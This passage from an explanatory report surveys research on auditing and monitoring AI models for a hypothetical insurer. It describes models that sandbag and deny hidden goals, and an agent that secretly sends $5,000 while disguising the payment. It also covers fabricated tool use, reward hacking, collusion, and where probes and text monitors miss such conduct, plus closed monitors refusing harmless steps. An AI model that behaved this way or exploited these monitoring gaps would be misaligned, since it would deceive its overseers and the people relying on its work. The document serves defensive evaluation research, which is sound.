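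In the first phase, the blue team had 160 person-hours and could read transcripts, try prompts and train probes, but could not retrain the models. It classified only one of the five models correctly. It rated each of the three honest models more than 90% likely to be sandbagging, and advised that only Cedar was fit to deploy. One of the honest models was a padded copy of a small model that the team used as its trusted reference. Because the copy appeared larger, the team expected it to perform better and read its ordinary failures as deliberate.

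The probes correctly indicated deception in Cedar across many tests, more consistently than in any other model. But they also reacted to harmless double negatives, and the probe on Oak produced a pattern that nobody could interpret. The team checked the probes by telling each model to underperform and seeing whether the score rose, and it rightly discarded Oak's probe after this check. It still did not trust the probes enough to act on the warning about Cedar. The insurer would face the same difficulty if a probe flagged its chosen model shortly before launch and no transcript looked wrong.

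In the second phase the team had another 80 person-hours and could retrain the models. It repeatedly trained a suspect model on a single correct answer to a test question, written by a stronger model, but ran out of time before it could retrain the padded copy. Cedar's scores jumped, and the team's estimate that it was sandbagging rose from 25% to 96%. The team also cleared one of the honest models. But it lost a correct answer by lowering its suspicion of Oak, which it had not had time to retrain on the one task where Oak underperformed. It finished with two correct answers out of five. When Taylor and colleagues later did this retraining, Oak's score rose by about 35 points.

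One training example was enough to restore the full performance of both sandbagging models, but it sometimes improved honest models too. An honest model gained 10 points on science questions after training on one answer, so a gain does not prove that a model was sandbagging. Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend the method to developers more for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. If training on well-settled claims makes the insurer's payments more accurate, the insurer does not need to know whether the model had been sandbagging. The examples should come from claims work, because training on other tasks did not reliably expose a model that underperformed on only one task. Taylor and colleagues also caution that a model locked with a key may be easier to restore than one whose own reasoning leads it to underperform, and that ten models and one blue team are too few to establish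 a detection rate.

Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use the speed of learning as evidence. A model that already has a habit in some circumstances should need less training to show it everywhere. The tester collects a few hundred blatant examples of the suspected behaviour and trains the model on them, but allows only a random fraction p of the trainable numbers to change. The tester then trains a second copy with no such limit and compares how strongly the two show the behaviour:

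R = (score after training a fraction p) ÷ (score after training everything)

If R is high for the suspect model but low for similar models or for unrelated behaviours, the suspect model probably already had the behaviour. The fraction of parameters that are trainable must be large enough to change the model, but not so large that every model learns the behaviour.

Kane and colleagues trained five small models to misbehave only when the system prompt said that nobody would review the answers, along with five controls that never misbehaved. Ten attacks, five prefills and five requests to play another character, drew out the bad behaviour equally often from both sets. Limited training distinguished the misbehaving model from its control in all five pairs. It also distinguished seven AuditBench models from the ordinary version of the same base model, even though the training examples were related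 to the hidden behaviour but did not match it exactly.

Their most relevant test for the insurer involved a behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model, sometimes falsely claims to have run code, much as a claims model might falsely say it had checked a price list. Only a large automated search had found prompts that trigger this. When Kane and colleagues trained 5% of the available numbers, R was 0.64 for fabricated code runs. It was zero for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours that the same search had failed to find. Runs on the small models took 14 to 89 minutes on one data-centre chip, so a deployer could do many of them.

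The method can test only for behaviour the tester already suspects, because it needs examples of that behaviour. It does not reveal what triggers the behaviour, and Kane and colleagues have not established how often it misses a behaviour or wrongly reports one. They note that a vendor with a fine-tuning service could adapt it to offer such tests without sharing weights.

Another approach trains models to describe their own behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) used hundreds of models with known planted behaviours to train one small add-on that makes each model describe its own. A tester can attach the add-on to a new model from the same family and ask about its behaviour. On AuditBench, an auditor with this tool succeeded 59% of the time, against 53% with the next-best tool in their comparison. However, Sheshadri and colleagues' own figure for raw completion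 is 58.0%, so the advantage may be as small as one point.

The add-on often reports behaviours that a model does not have. With it, 33.0% of answers from the two sandbagging models in the British contest described some form of sandbagging, but so did 15.8% of answers from AuditBench models that do not sandbag. The add-on also works less well on behaviours that were in the model before the add-on's training began. In one comparison, 8% to 10% of answers revealed such behaviours, against 22% to 26% when the behaviours were added later. That is a serious drawback for a company that downloads a finished model, because anything hidden in it is already there. The add-on is better suited to checking fine-tuned versions, for instance if the insurer hires a contractor to adapt the model to its claims. Even then, it may reveal behaviours without their cause. On a reconstruction of Marks and colleagues'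 model, it revealed 16 of the model's 52 known biases, compared with two without the add-on, but no answer stated the aim behind them.

### Bias that a simple swap missed

Bias is the hidden behaviour that an insurer is most likely to have to answer for, and the obvious test is to change one word in a file and compare the results. Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026), in *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, compared that test with one that changes the model's activations instead. They first find the direction in the activations that distinguishes feminine from masculine text. For each applicant they remove whatever the activations already contain along that direction, then add a chosen amount of it:

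new activations = old activations − existing gender component + λ × gender direction

They vary λ from −1 (masculine) to 1 (feminine) and record the model's prediction each time. The slope of the prediction against λ measures how much the prediction depends on gender. For a model that ignores gender, the slope would be close to zero.

In one task, Cyberey and colleagues had models label 1,000 real credit profiles as good or bad risks. Changing the stated gender from male to female moved Llama 3.1 8B's average probability of "bad" by only 0.7 percentage points. The steering test gave a slope of 5.1 points, with men rated as the worse risks. The two numbers measure slightly different things, and a large slope might only mean that the researchers had pushed the activations to values they would never reach in practice.

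The researchers therefore built a better output test, replacing the stated gender with first names from American birth records. With names that parents had given only to boys or only to girls, the gap between men and women was 4.3 points, close to the steering result. The gap shrank to 1.3 points or less when they included names less exclusive to one sex. For a finance model in the same test, the simple swap had indicated bias in the wrong direction, while the result with names matched the steering result. On two other tasks, university admissions and medical questions, both methods found little bias in most models, so steering does not find bias everywhere.

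The results for a simulated criminal trial are less certain. Saul-7B, a model for legal work, convicted speakers of African American English about 3 points more often than speakers of standard American English. Steering towards the model's representation of Black speakers gave a slope of nearly 20 points. But a steering direction taken from a different set of texts gave a slope of less than 5 points, and when the prompt stated the speaker's race, the model convicted Black speakers almost 15 points *less* often. Nobody has yet run the equivalent of the names test to find out which figure describes the model's behaviour in use.

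In the credit task, access to activations was useful because it showed that the first output test was too weak. The names test, which works on any API, confirmed the bias. Claim files contain names, so the insurer can run this test on both candidate models. It should use many strongly gendered names, and names associated with different ethnic groups, rather than rely on changing "Mr" to "Mrs". Steering is still useful for characteristics that are hard to express in a word or a name, provided the insurer checks for a matching effect in the outputs before acting on the result.

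### How far planted behaviours resemble natural ones

Most of these success rates come from models that researchers deliberately altered with a short period of extra training. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that such training changes a small and unusually readable part of a model, which may make the behaviour easier to find than one that developed gradually. For an earlier draft, Cywiński and colleagues trained two of their three kinds of model only on material connected with the secret, and white-box tools worked unrealistically well on the secret word. The advantage disappeared after they mixed in ten times as much unrelated conversation. *How to train your model organism* (2026) cites a finding that interpretability results on models with planted behaviour depend strongly and unpredictably on the training recipe. A deployer should therefore be wary of any tool whose record comes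 from only one set of such models.

The bias could also be in the opposite direction. AuditBench and the sandbagging contest used models built to be difficult to catch. An accidental fault in the insurer's model would not be deliberately hidden, and might appear in ordinary answers that anyone could read.

In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026) studied models that already concealed knowledge, rather than training models to do so for the experiment. Chinese developers train their open-weight models to avoid politically sensitive subjects. When asked about the Tiananmen Square protests or the treatment of Uyghurs, Qwen3 models often refuse or state falsehoods, but they occasionally answer correctly, so they must have the knowledge. The researchers wrote 90 test questions with more than 1,500 checked facts and measured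 how many of those facts each technique could extract.

Several techniques that had looked promising did help. Raw text completion worked well, particularly when the text introduced an "Unbiased AI" and the model continued from there. Ordinary prefilling also helped, as did fine-tuning on general examples of honesty unrelated to China. Over ten answers per question, this fine-tuning raised the share of facts that one of the two Qwen3 models revealed from 26% to 73%. Sampling the user's turn, which had succeeded more than 90% of the time on two of Cywiński and colleagues' secrets, made the answers less honest. Casademunt and colleagues found no evidence that sparse autoencoders helped. No technique removed all the falsehoods.

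Customers of closed models can use two of the methods that worked best. One is to put 16 truthful question-and-answer pairs before the sensitive question, which was among the best ways to get an honest answer. Much of the effect seems to come from filling the context with earlier conversation, since unrelated chat also helped. The other method detects falsehoods by showing the model its own answer as if another model had written it and asking whether it is accurate. This was nearly as accurate as using an uncensored model from OpenAI. Probes on activations matched this self-checking method on one of the two Qwen3 models and did worse on the other, but needed less computation. Raw completion and the 16 question-and-answer pairs also worked on three much larger open-weight models, including DeepSeek-R1. Casademunt and colleagues tested these three using only methods that did not require loading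 the weights themselves.

Censorship is still an imperfect stand-in for the hidden behaviour that worries the insurer. Developers put it there deliberately, it covers subjects that everyone can name in advance, and Casademunt and colleagues favoured questions that the models sometimes answer truthfully. A slight preference for one repair firm would be narrower, and the insurer might never think to ask about it. With downloaded weights, the insurer can at least test how well its staff would detect such a preference. One engineer could train it into a copy of the model, mix that copy with untouched ones, and ask colleagues to identify it. If they miss it or flag an untouched copy, the insurer will know that their finding nothing in the real model is weak reassurance.

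## Experiments on catching failures during use

A hidden preference that audits miss before launch may still be detectable when the model acts on it. The insurer can therefore check each recommendation as the model makes it and send doubtful ones to a clerk. A probe checks recommendations using the model's activations, so the insurer itself has to run the model. A text monitor uses only the claim file and the recommendation, so it can check any model, open or closed.

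### Training and running a probe

Engineers begin by collecting and labelling transcripts. To detect invented policy clauses, they might take a few thousand recommendations and mark which cited clauses exist. The good and bad examples should come from the same model. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested a detector that looks for sandbagging in a model's text. It caught 89% of cases when the test mixed texts from several models, but only 2% when all the texts came from one model, because it had learned to tell the models apart.

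The engineers then run each transcript through the model, save the activations from one or more layers, and fit a classifier to them. The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations for one token, w is the list of weights, b is a constant, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Fitting the probe means adjusting w and b until bad examples score close to 1 and good ones close to 0. If the model has 4,096 activations per token, fitting adjusts only 4,097 numbers, and the model does not change.

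A recommendation contains many tokens, so the engineers also have to combine their scores. For a single invented clause number, they might take the highest score among its tokens. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) found in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* that some form of average over all the tokens worked best for classifying a whole conversation.

The last step is to set a threshold above which the probe raises an alarm. The engineers score a large set of harmless cases and might choose the score that only 1% of them exceed, which gives a *false-positive rate* (the share of harmless cases that the probe wrongly flags) of 1%. *Recall* is the share of real failures that the probe flags at that threshold. Researchers also report *AUROC*, the chance that the probe scores a random failure above a random harmless case. Guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and a perfect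 probe gives 100%. A probe can have a high AUROC and still miss most failures at a low false-positive rate, so a deployer should ask for recall as well.

Small errors in setting a probe's threshold can greatly change the results. In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) reported that a linear probe caught 95% to 99% of deceptive responses at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the published code for setting the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive responses.

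### Cost and blind spots

A text monitor takes less preparation than a probe. The insurer describes the problem in a prompt, and the monitor returns a score and reasons that a clerk can read, while a probe returns only a number.

However, a text monitor has to run a language model for every check. If the claims model works in many steps, the monitor has to reprocess the growing record at each one. In one set of tests by Hollinsworth and colleagues, 228 steps went unchecked because the record no longer fitted into the monitor's context. A probe reuses activations the model has already computed. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their probes needed about a millionth of the computation of text monitors with similar accuracy. The saving matters most to a company that handles millions of conversations a day. An insurer with 10,000 small claims a month could probably afford to run a text monitor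 on all of them.

The two methods also draw on different evidence. A text monitor can compare a recommendation with the policy and detect a mistake even if the claims model's activations contain no sign of it. It may mistake wrong answers for suspicious ones, as Lin and colleagues found, but the insurer wants to catch both. A probe can use only the model's activations, but these may contain information that the text doesn't show, as with the introspective falsehoods described earlier.

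### Agents with a hidden task

Hollinsworth and colleagues, who published their comparison in October 2026, work at the AI safety organisation FAR.AI. In March, the organisation had already argued in *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2026) that methods using a model's internals were more promising. That earlier position is a reason to check whether the text monitors in the comparison had a fair chance.

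The researchers trained their probes on 163,016 transcripts, half of which contain a falsehood that the rest of the transcript exposes. About three quarters come from existing question sets, extended with a follow-up such as "Did you answer accurately?" and a reply that is either true or false. The labels depend on the transcript rather than on the model, so a deployer can train a probe on its own model's activations on the published data without labelling anything.

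For the main test, nine open-weight models worked as agents in SHADE-Arena, a set of simulated office and personal tasks. Hollinsworth and colleagues used 14 scenarios and planned 50 runs per scenario for each model. In one scenario, the user asks the agent to pay back friends after a holiday. In half of the runs, a system prompt that the user cannot see also tells the agent to send $5,000 to a stranger. One model scheduled that payment as "Cabo trip - resort fees". Another language model marked the first step that served the hidden task. That step and all later ones counted as bad, and all other steps as harmless.

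After each step, the researchers added the question "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" to a copy of the transcript. They ran the probe once with the answer "No" and once with "Yes", and used the difference between the two scores. This removes the effect of anything that raises both scores equally, such as the subject of the conversation.

The best probe reached an AUROC of 98.7%, against 97.7% for the strongest text monitor given only the agent's actions. The gap was wider at a false-positive rate of 1%. On Qwen3.5-397B, a large open-weight model, the best probe flagged 73% of the bad steps. It beat Kimi K3, a still larger open-weight model used as a text monitor, by 25 to 28 percentage points across SHADE-Arena and BashArena, a second test built on 628 programming and system-administration tasks.

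The researchers also tried three closed models as text monitors: Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The table gives the share of bad steps that the best probe and the best of these monitors flagged in SHADE-Arena. A dash means none of the closed monitors could flag any steps without exceeding the false-positive limit.

| Agent | Best probe, 1% limit | Best closed monitor, 1% limit | Best probe, 5% limit | Best closed monitor, 5% limit |
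|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 73.0% | – | 93.6% | 77.0% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 45.6% | – | 78.9% | 88.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 64.5% | 65.1% | 89.2% | 92.0% |

At a false-positive rate of 5%, a closed text monitor was the better choice for two of these three agents. It needs only the agent's visible actions, so the insurer could also use one to watch a closed claims model. The probe's advantage is clearer when false alarms have to be rare. In BashArena, with false positives limited to 1%, one type of probe flagged 73%, 66% and 92% of the bad steps on the three agents, while the best text monitor flagged 42%, 51% and 76% of the same steps.

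Suppose the insurer's model makes 10,000 small-claim recommendations a month and 50 of them are bad. If the Qwen3.5-397B rates held for these claims, a 1% limit on false positives would give the clerks about 100 false alarms and 37 real ones. A 5% limit would catch 10 more bad recommendations but add nearly 400 false alarms. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that false positives may be a problem in practice. They also set each threshold on the same steps they used for the test. The insurer would have to choose its threshold in advance, so its false-positive rate might be higher.

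### Whether the text monitors had a fair chance

The closed monitors did badly at the 1% false-positive limit partly because they or their providers refused requests, and Hollinsworth and colleagues counted each refusal as an alarm. On Qwen3.5-397B's runs, Opus 5.5 refused about half of the bad steps but also about 5% of the harmless ones, so no threshold could bring its false positives down to 1%. GPT-6.1 Sol refused few requests in SHADE-Arena but often gave harmless steps the maximum suspicion score. Most of Opus's refusals cited a policy on cyberattacks. Household claims should rarely trigger such a policy, so a closed monitor might do better for the insurer than it did here.

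None of the text monitors could read the agent's reasoning, which many models write out before they act. Hollinsworth and colleagues withheld it because they expect that future models' reasoning may not reveal what those models are doing. An insurer that runs an open-weight model can show the reasoning to a monitor today, so the comparison understates what the insurer's text monitor could do.

The monitors also could not see the system prompt containing the hidden task, whereas the model whose activations the probe used had that prompt in its context. *What Do Collusion Probes Read?* (2026), a study of groups of agents that secretly cooperate, reports that probes detected the instruction to collude rather than the decision to collude. The SHADE-Arena design partly controls for this problem. On Qwen3.5-397B, about a third of the harmless steps came from runs in which the agent had the hidden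 instruction but had not yet acted on it. A probe that responded only to the instruction would have flagged those steps too. However, the insurer's prompt will not contain an instruction to favour a particular repair firm, and a preference acquired in training may produce a weaker signal.

### Model size

Probes worked poorly on small models. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe flagged 14% of bad steps in the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, 46% in the 9-billion model, and between 73% and 75% in the three larger ones (27, 122 and 397 billion). The figures for Nvidia's three Nemotron-3 models also rose with size, from 23% to 39% to 46%. Each model generated its own runs, so the tests were not identical. For example, the smallest Qwen model started the hidden task in only about a third of the runs that called for it.

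Cooney and colleagues found a similar pattern when they instructed 31 open-weight models to lie about facts the models knew. Lies by more capable models were easier to detect with every method they tried, though the relationship was weak for some methods.

This removes one possible reason for the insurer to accept a much weaker model. A tiny model is cheap to run and easy to study, but it makes more mistakes on claims and its activations give poorer warnings. In the Qwen family, the probe results stopped improving at 27 billion parameters, and a model of that size is far cheaper to run than the largest version. The insurer could try a model of about that size first and move to a larger one only if it makes too many mistakes on claims.

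### Denials of a hidden goal

Four months before the FAR.AI results, Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute had reported much worse results. They wanted test models that were definitely lying. A model fine-tuned to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is another colour, and they found little evidence of such conflicting beliefs in most of the earlier test models they surveyed. They therefore trained 13 models that state a hidden belief in their reasoning and deny it in their answers. One kind invents citations, another assumes the user is a woman, and another deliberately does badly at maths questions in English.

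They compared four detectors. The first was a linear probe that followed the design of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. The second was a probe that used activations from the moment the model answered "yes" or "no" when asked whether it had just lied. The third asked the model 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions and looked for a pattern in the token probabilities. The fourth was GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the model's reasoning and answer.

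The table shows their results as *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers not flagged. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Detector | Lies that a prompt induced | Denials of a trained-in behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 85% | 52% |
| Probe on "did you lie?" | 81% | 65% |
| Token probabilities on 50 unrelated questions | 85% | 50% |
| Language model reading the reasoning | not comparable | 82% |

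The reasoning monitor had an advantage because Cooney and colleagues had discarded any answer whose reasoning did not clearly show the hidden belief. The probes were also more useful than their balanced accuracy suggests. Both had an AUROC of 75%, which means they scored a random lie above a random honest answer 75% of the time. Much of the loss in balanced accuracy probably came from the threshold, which the researchers had set using ordinary chat.

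Hollinsworth and colleagues later tested seven of these models again. Against a similar set of honest answers, their best type of probe had a median AUROC of 94%, compared with 75% for the better of the earlier probes. The new probe used six layers and every token of the last exchange, while the earlier one used one layer and one token. When Hollinsworth and colleagues limited their probe to one token and one of the deeper layers, it scored between 74% and 86%, depending on the layer. The extra layers and tokens therefore explain between just under half of the improvement and all of it. Hollinsworth and colleagues did not separate the effects of the other changes, which included training the probe on far more varied transcripts instead of Cooney and colleagues' questions about which country a city is in.

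In that comparison, the new probe used activations computed with the model's reasoning still in context, and that reasoning stated the hidden goal. With the reasoning removed and an eighth model added, the probe's median score was 90.8%. Its lowest score was 63%, on the model that underperforms at maths, but this rose to 93% when the conversation already contained a maths question and the model's answer. Adding an example of the behaviour raised the score for all eight models. The insurer should therefore question its model straight after it has decided a claim, and not only in a separate interview.

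### How much token probabilities reveal

The insurer may not need activations to catch such denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues' token-probability method, which asks each model whether it answered truthfully, had a median AUROC of 91.3%, compared with 90.8% for the probe. At a 2% false-positive rate, it caught a median of 39% of the lies, and the probe caught 40%. Neither would be adequate on its own, but the token-probability method is simpler. It needs no training data, and the insurer could use it through any host that returns token probabilities for an open-weight model, without running its own machines. Customers of the strongest closed models cannot use it, for the reasons given earlier.

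Token probabilities did less well in the other tests. In both SHADE-Arena and BashArena, the best probe on each of the three largest agents flagged more bad steps than they did. How the model is questioned also matters, as the 50 unrelated questions that Cooney and colleagues used did not help them detect trained-in lies. Grey-box access may give most of the benefit to an insurer that mainly wants to question its model, but the evidence for using activations is stronger for monitoring a model that acts in many steps.

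### Falsehoods that nobody trained in

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested falsehoods that arose without special training. In one experiment, they picked multiple-choice questions that a model answered the same way in all ten attempts. They then added a note that the answer key gave a different letter, and kept the cases where the model switched its answer and argued for the new one without mentioning the key. Something similar could happen in a claim file if a customer writes that an adjuster has already approved the payment.

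The best type of probe separated these answers from honest ones almost perfectly on most models with at least 9 billion parameters. Here the researchers fixed the threshold beforehand on other data, so the result is closer to what a deployer would get. On all but the two smallest models, the probe caught between 53% and 97% of the false answers while flagging at most 7% of the honest ones. On those two, it flagged far too many honest answers. Token probabilities again did about as well on the larger models.

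Another experiment used the politically sensitive questions described earlier, on which Chinese-developed models often make false statements. All four types of probe had an AUROC of at least 98% on every model except the smallest, where they scored between 61% and 80%. Comparing token probabilities gave AUROCs between 70% and 96% on the Qwen models.

The labels behind these figures came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which judged each answer from its text. A text monitor from a vendor that does not share the censorship could therefore find the same falsehoods. Hollinsworth and colleagues were imagining a deployer with access only to Chinese-developed models, which might all miss the same falsehoods when used as text monitors. The insurer is not limited to those models and could use another vendor's model as the monitor.

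The test also left out the difficult cases. Haiku scored each answer from 0 to 100 for falsehood, and the researchers used only answers above 90 or below 10. That excluded 81% to 92% of each model's answers, including the partly misleading ones that a deployer would most want help with. The honest answers for each model came from 2 to 22 questions, so a probe may have had only a few subjects on which to raise a false alarm.

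### Invented facts

For the insurer, an invented policy clause or repair estimate is a more ordinary risk than a hidden goal. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag made-up names, dates and citations as a model writes. They had Claude Sonnet 4 search the web for each name, date and citation in thousands of answers and label it as supported or not. They then trained the probes to predict that label from the activations of the item's tokens.

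The table shows the share of invented items that each method caught on Llama 3.3 70B at a false-positive rate of 10%. The long answers are several paragraphs long, and the short ones are responses to trivia questions.

| Method | Long answers | Short answers |
|---|---|---|
| How improbable the model's own words were | 30% | 50% |
| How uncertain the model was at each token | 30% | 55% |
| How much the meaning varied over repeated answers | 39% | 55% |
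| Linear probe | 65% | 86% |
| Probe with small trained changes to the model | 72% | 95% |

The first two methods require only token probabilities, and they did much worse than probes in this test. They compared better on short answers from the smaller Llama 3.1 8B, where the uncertainty measure caught 86% of invented items and the linear probe caught 76%. Token probabilities may therefore be enough if the insurer's model returns only a decision and a clause number, but a probe has a clearer advantage if the model writes a full explanation.

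Even the best probe is not accurate enough to use alone. In a further test, the model stopped and declined to answer whenever the probe's score was too high. Obeso and colleagues found that cutting invented answers by a useful amount also eliminated about half of the correct ones, a trade-off they consider impractical. Their labels were also noisy. When they inserted known errors into Wikipedia passages, their labelling process found 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged items.

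The probes were not designed to catch the insurer's most common mistake, contradicting a document in the claim file. For example, a figure misread from a repair estimate is a real number in the wrong place, not an invented one. A program that searches the policy would be cheaper and more reliable than a probe for checking clause numbers.

An insurer that prefers the closed model could pass that model's recommendation through a smaller open-weight model and run a probe on the smaller model's activations. This requires an extra run, as a text monitor does. In the paper, a probe built on one model also detected invented items in text that other models had written, usually with an AUROC only 2 to 4 points lower than on its own model's text. Obeso and colleagues tested this only among five open-weight models of up to 70 billion parameters, and every probe did worse on text from the larger ones,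 perhaps because a small model lacks the knowledge to recognise a stronger model's errors. The insurer would have to test whether the method still works on text from a current closed model.

### Cheating on a task

A model that marks a price comparison as done without opening the price list is misreporting its own actions. Hollinsworth and colleagues published training data that includes some conversations in which an assistant misreports what a tool did, so a probe trained on that data might detect this. They also cite work by Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues (2026) as a sign that probes can detect cheating in coding environments.

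There may be too few real examples of cheating to train a probe. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) describes a way to create artificial ones. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of a small model on examples of cheating and another on ordinary conversations, then trained a detector on the activations of both. They applied it to copies trained on mixtures in which between 5% and 90% of the examples involved cheating, and compared its classifications with GPT-4o's, which were based on the outputs. The insurer could similarly train one copy of its model to fake price checks and use that copy's activations as the bad examples. This detector could still miss cheating that arises differently, so the insurer should also test it on any real cases it finds.

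A single probe for every kind of dishonesty is unlikely to work well. In *One Probe Won’t Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) improved AUROC by about 3 points with one general probe. Choosing the best probe for each type of deception after seeing the results would have gained nearly 11 points. The larger figure is an upper limit, since a deployer cannot choose with hindsight. Still, the result suggests that the insurer should build separate probes for the failures it fears most and use its own claims to test each one.

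The log already records whether the model opened the price list, so a probe is more useful when the model opened the list but reported a comparison it had not made.

### Combining probes with text monitors

Hollinsworth and colleagues note that earlier direct comparisons of probes and text monitors had mixed results. They list Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025) among the studies in which probes did at least as well as text monitors, and AuditBench as a case in which tools that use a model's internals failed to help an auditor. The two methods draw on different evidence, so a deployer with access to both can combine them.

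McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to detect conversations in which a mistake could cause serious harm, such as requests for medical advice. An insurer might want to use such a probe to send a clerk any claim in which a family has lost its home, whatever the amount. The researchers trained the probes on artificial conversations written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other datasets. At a false-positive rate of 1%, the best probe caught 43% of the high-stakes conversations and the best text monitor caught 55%.

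They then ran the probe on every conversation, passed only the cases it was least sure about to a text monitor, and averaged the two scores. For most of the text monitors they tried, the combination did better than either method alone. With one monitor, it matched the monitor's full performance at 40% of the usual workload. The probe could not improve the strongest monitor, a 70-billion-parameter model, but could make it cheaper to use. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) cites the cost of text monitoring as the reason for such two-stage systems. It also lists probe designs from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which can run probes on their own closed models.

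A probe improved noticeably after extra training on only 32 labelled conversations from the setting in which it would be used, half of them high-stakes. With more examples, it outperformed the best prompted text monitor. McKenzie and colleagues did not give the text monitors the same extra training, so the comparison was uneven. The result is still encouraging for an insurer that has thousands of old claims and could label a few dozen in an afternoon.

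Local examples would also expose some of the probe's cruder errors. McKenzie and colleagues found that it rated a harmless message about collecting a food delivery as high-stakes because the message mentioned an "emergency" exit, and that the phrase "responsible money laundering" could lead it to miss a serious request. Even letters about small claims are full of words such as "emergency" and "flood", so the insurer should test a probe on ordinary letters containing them before relying on its alarms.

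## How far open models trail closed ones

How much capability the insurer gives up by choosing an open-weight model depends on the date, the kind of task and the size of model it can run. Published estimates put open models about two to ten months behind closed ones.

### Points and months

Researchers express the gap either as a difference in score or as a length of time. The research institute Epoch AI merges the results of many benchmarks (standard tests for models) into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150. On 20 April 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model that scores 151.6. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5, a closed model that scores 158.2. The gap in points is a subtraction:

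158.2 − 151.6 = 6.6 points

*Capability lag* is the time between a closed model reaching a score and the first open-weight model matching it. To find it for Kimi K2.6, look back for the first closed model that scored at least 151.6. GPT-5 had fallen just short in August 2025, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro passed the mark with 153.5 on 18 November:

18 November 2025 to 20 April 2026 = 153 days, or about five months

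Both results are rough. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for Kimi K2.6 is 148 to 159, which includes GPT-5.5's score.

Lag also does not predict how long open models will take to match today's best closed models, because it only measures how old closed models were when open ones matched them. An insurer that decided in April to wait for an open equivalent of GPT-5.5 could not count on having one by September.

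In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open models trailed closed ones by an average of three months and about 7 points. In May 2026, it reported averages of four months and 8 points for the period since January. The extra point may mean little, because Epoch AI's scores for old models change from one edition to the next. For example, OpenAI's o3 trailed GPT-5 by almost 6 points in the October figures but by less than 3 in the May figures.

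The May figures also seem inconsistent with the long-run trend. Epoch AI calculated in September 2026 that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, or 1.2 points a month. At that rate, the score would rise by less than 5 points in four months, and an 8-point gap would take almost seven months to close.

Much of the discrepancy arises because the best closed score rises in steps. It jumped from 150.0 in August to 153.5 in November, passing Kimi K2.6's score of 151.6, so Kimi K2.6's lag is counted from the November release and comes to five months. If closed models had improved smoothly between those releases, they would have passed 151.6 in late September, and the lag would have been almost seven months. A new top closed model also widens the gap in points immediately, but adds nothing to the lag that day.

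The gap between open and closed models can sound smaller in months than in points. Epoch AI compares its 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. An insurer that accepts a "four-month" lag may be giving up as much capability as OpenAI gained in those eight and a half months.

### One model, five measurements

The lag also depends on the test. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026. It was probably the most capable open-weight model at that time, and three groups compared it with closed models. *How far behind is open-source AI?* uses the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US standards agency NIST. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight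 Models on Cyber?*, published in July, reports tests of hacking skills by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI).

| Measurement of GLM-5.2 | Closed model at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| AISI, short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, all hacking tests | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| CAISI, overall capability | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
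| AISI, long simulated attacks | Claude Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

AISI's short tasks each test one skill. In the long simulation that AISI describes in most detail, a model must complete 32 steps to take over a company network, about 20 hours of work for a human expert. AISI treats the result as weaker evidence because it has few such simulations, and because a model may stall either because it lacks hacking skill or because it cannot sustain a long plan. If trouble sustaining long plans explains part of the gap, the insurer could expect a smaller gap on its own work, since reading one claim file is a short task.

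AISI's overall estimate of the gap was four to seven months, down from the six to ten months it had measured for open models released in the first nine months of 2025. The gap has not obviously narrowed since. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Epoch AI, October 2026) puts GLM-5.3, Z.ai's next model, six to seven months behind. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that an open model had matched a closed one from June on three new simulations, and that the gap had "broadly held".

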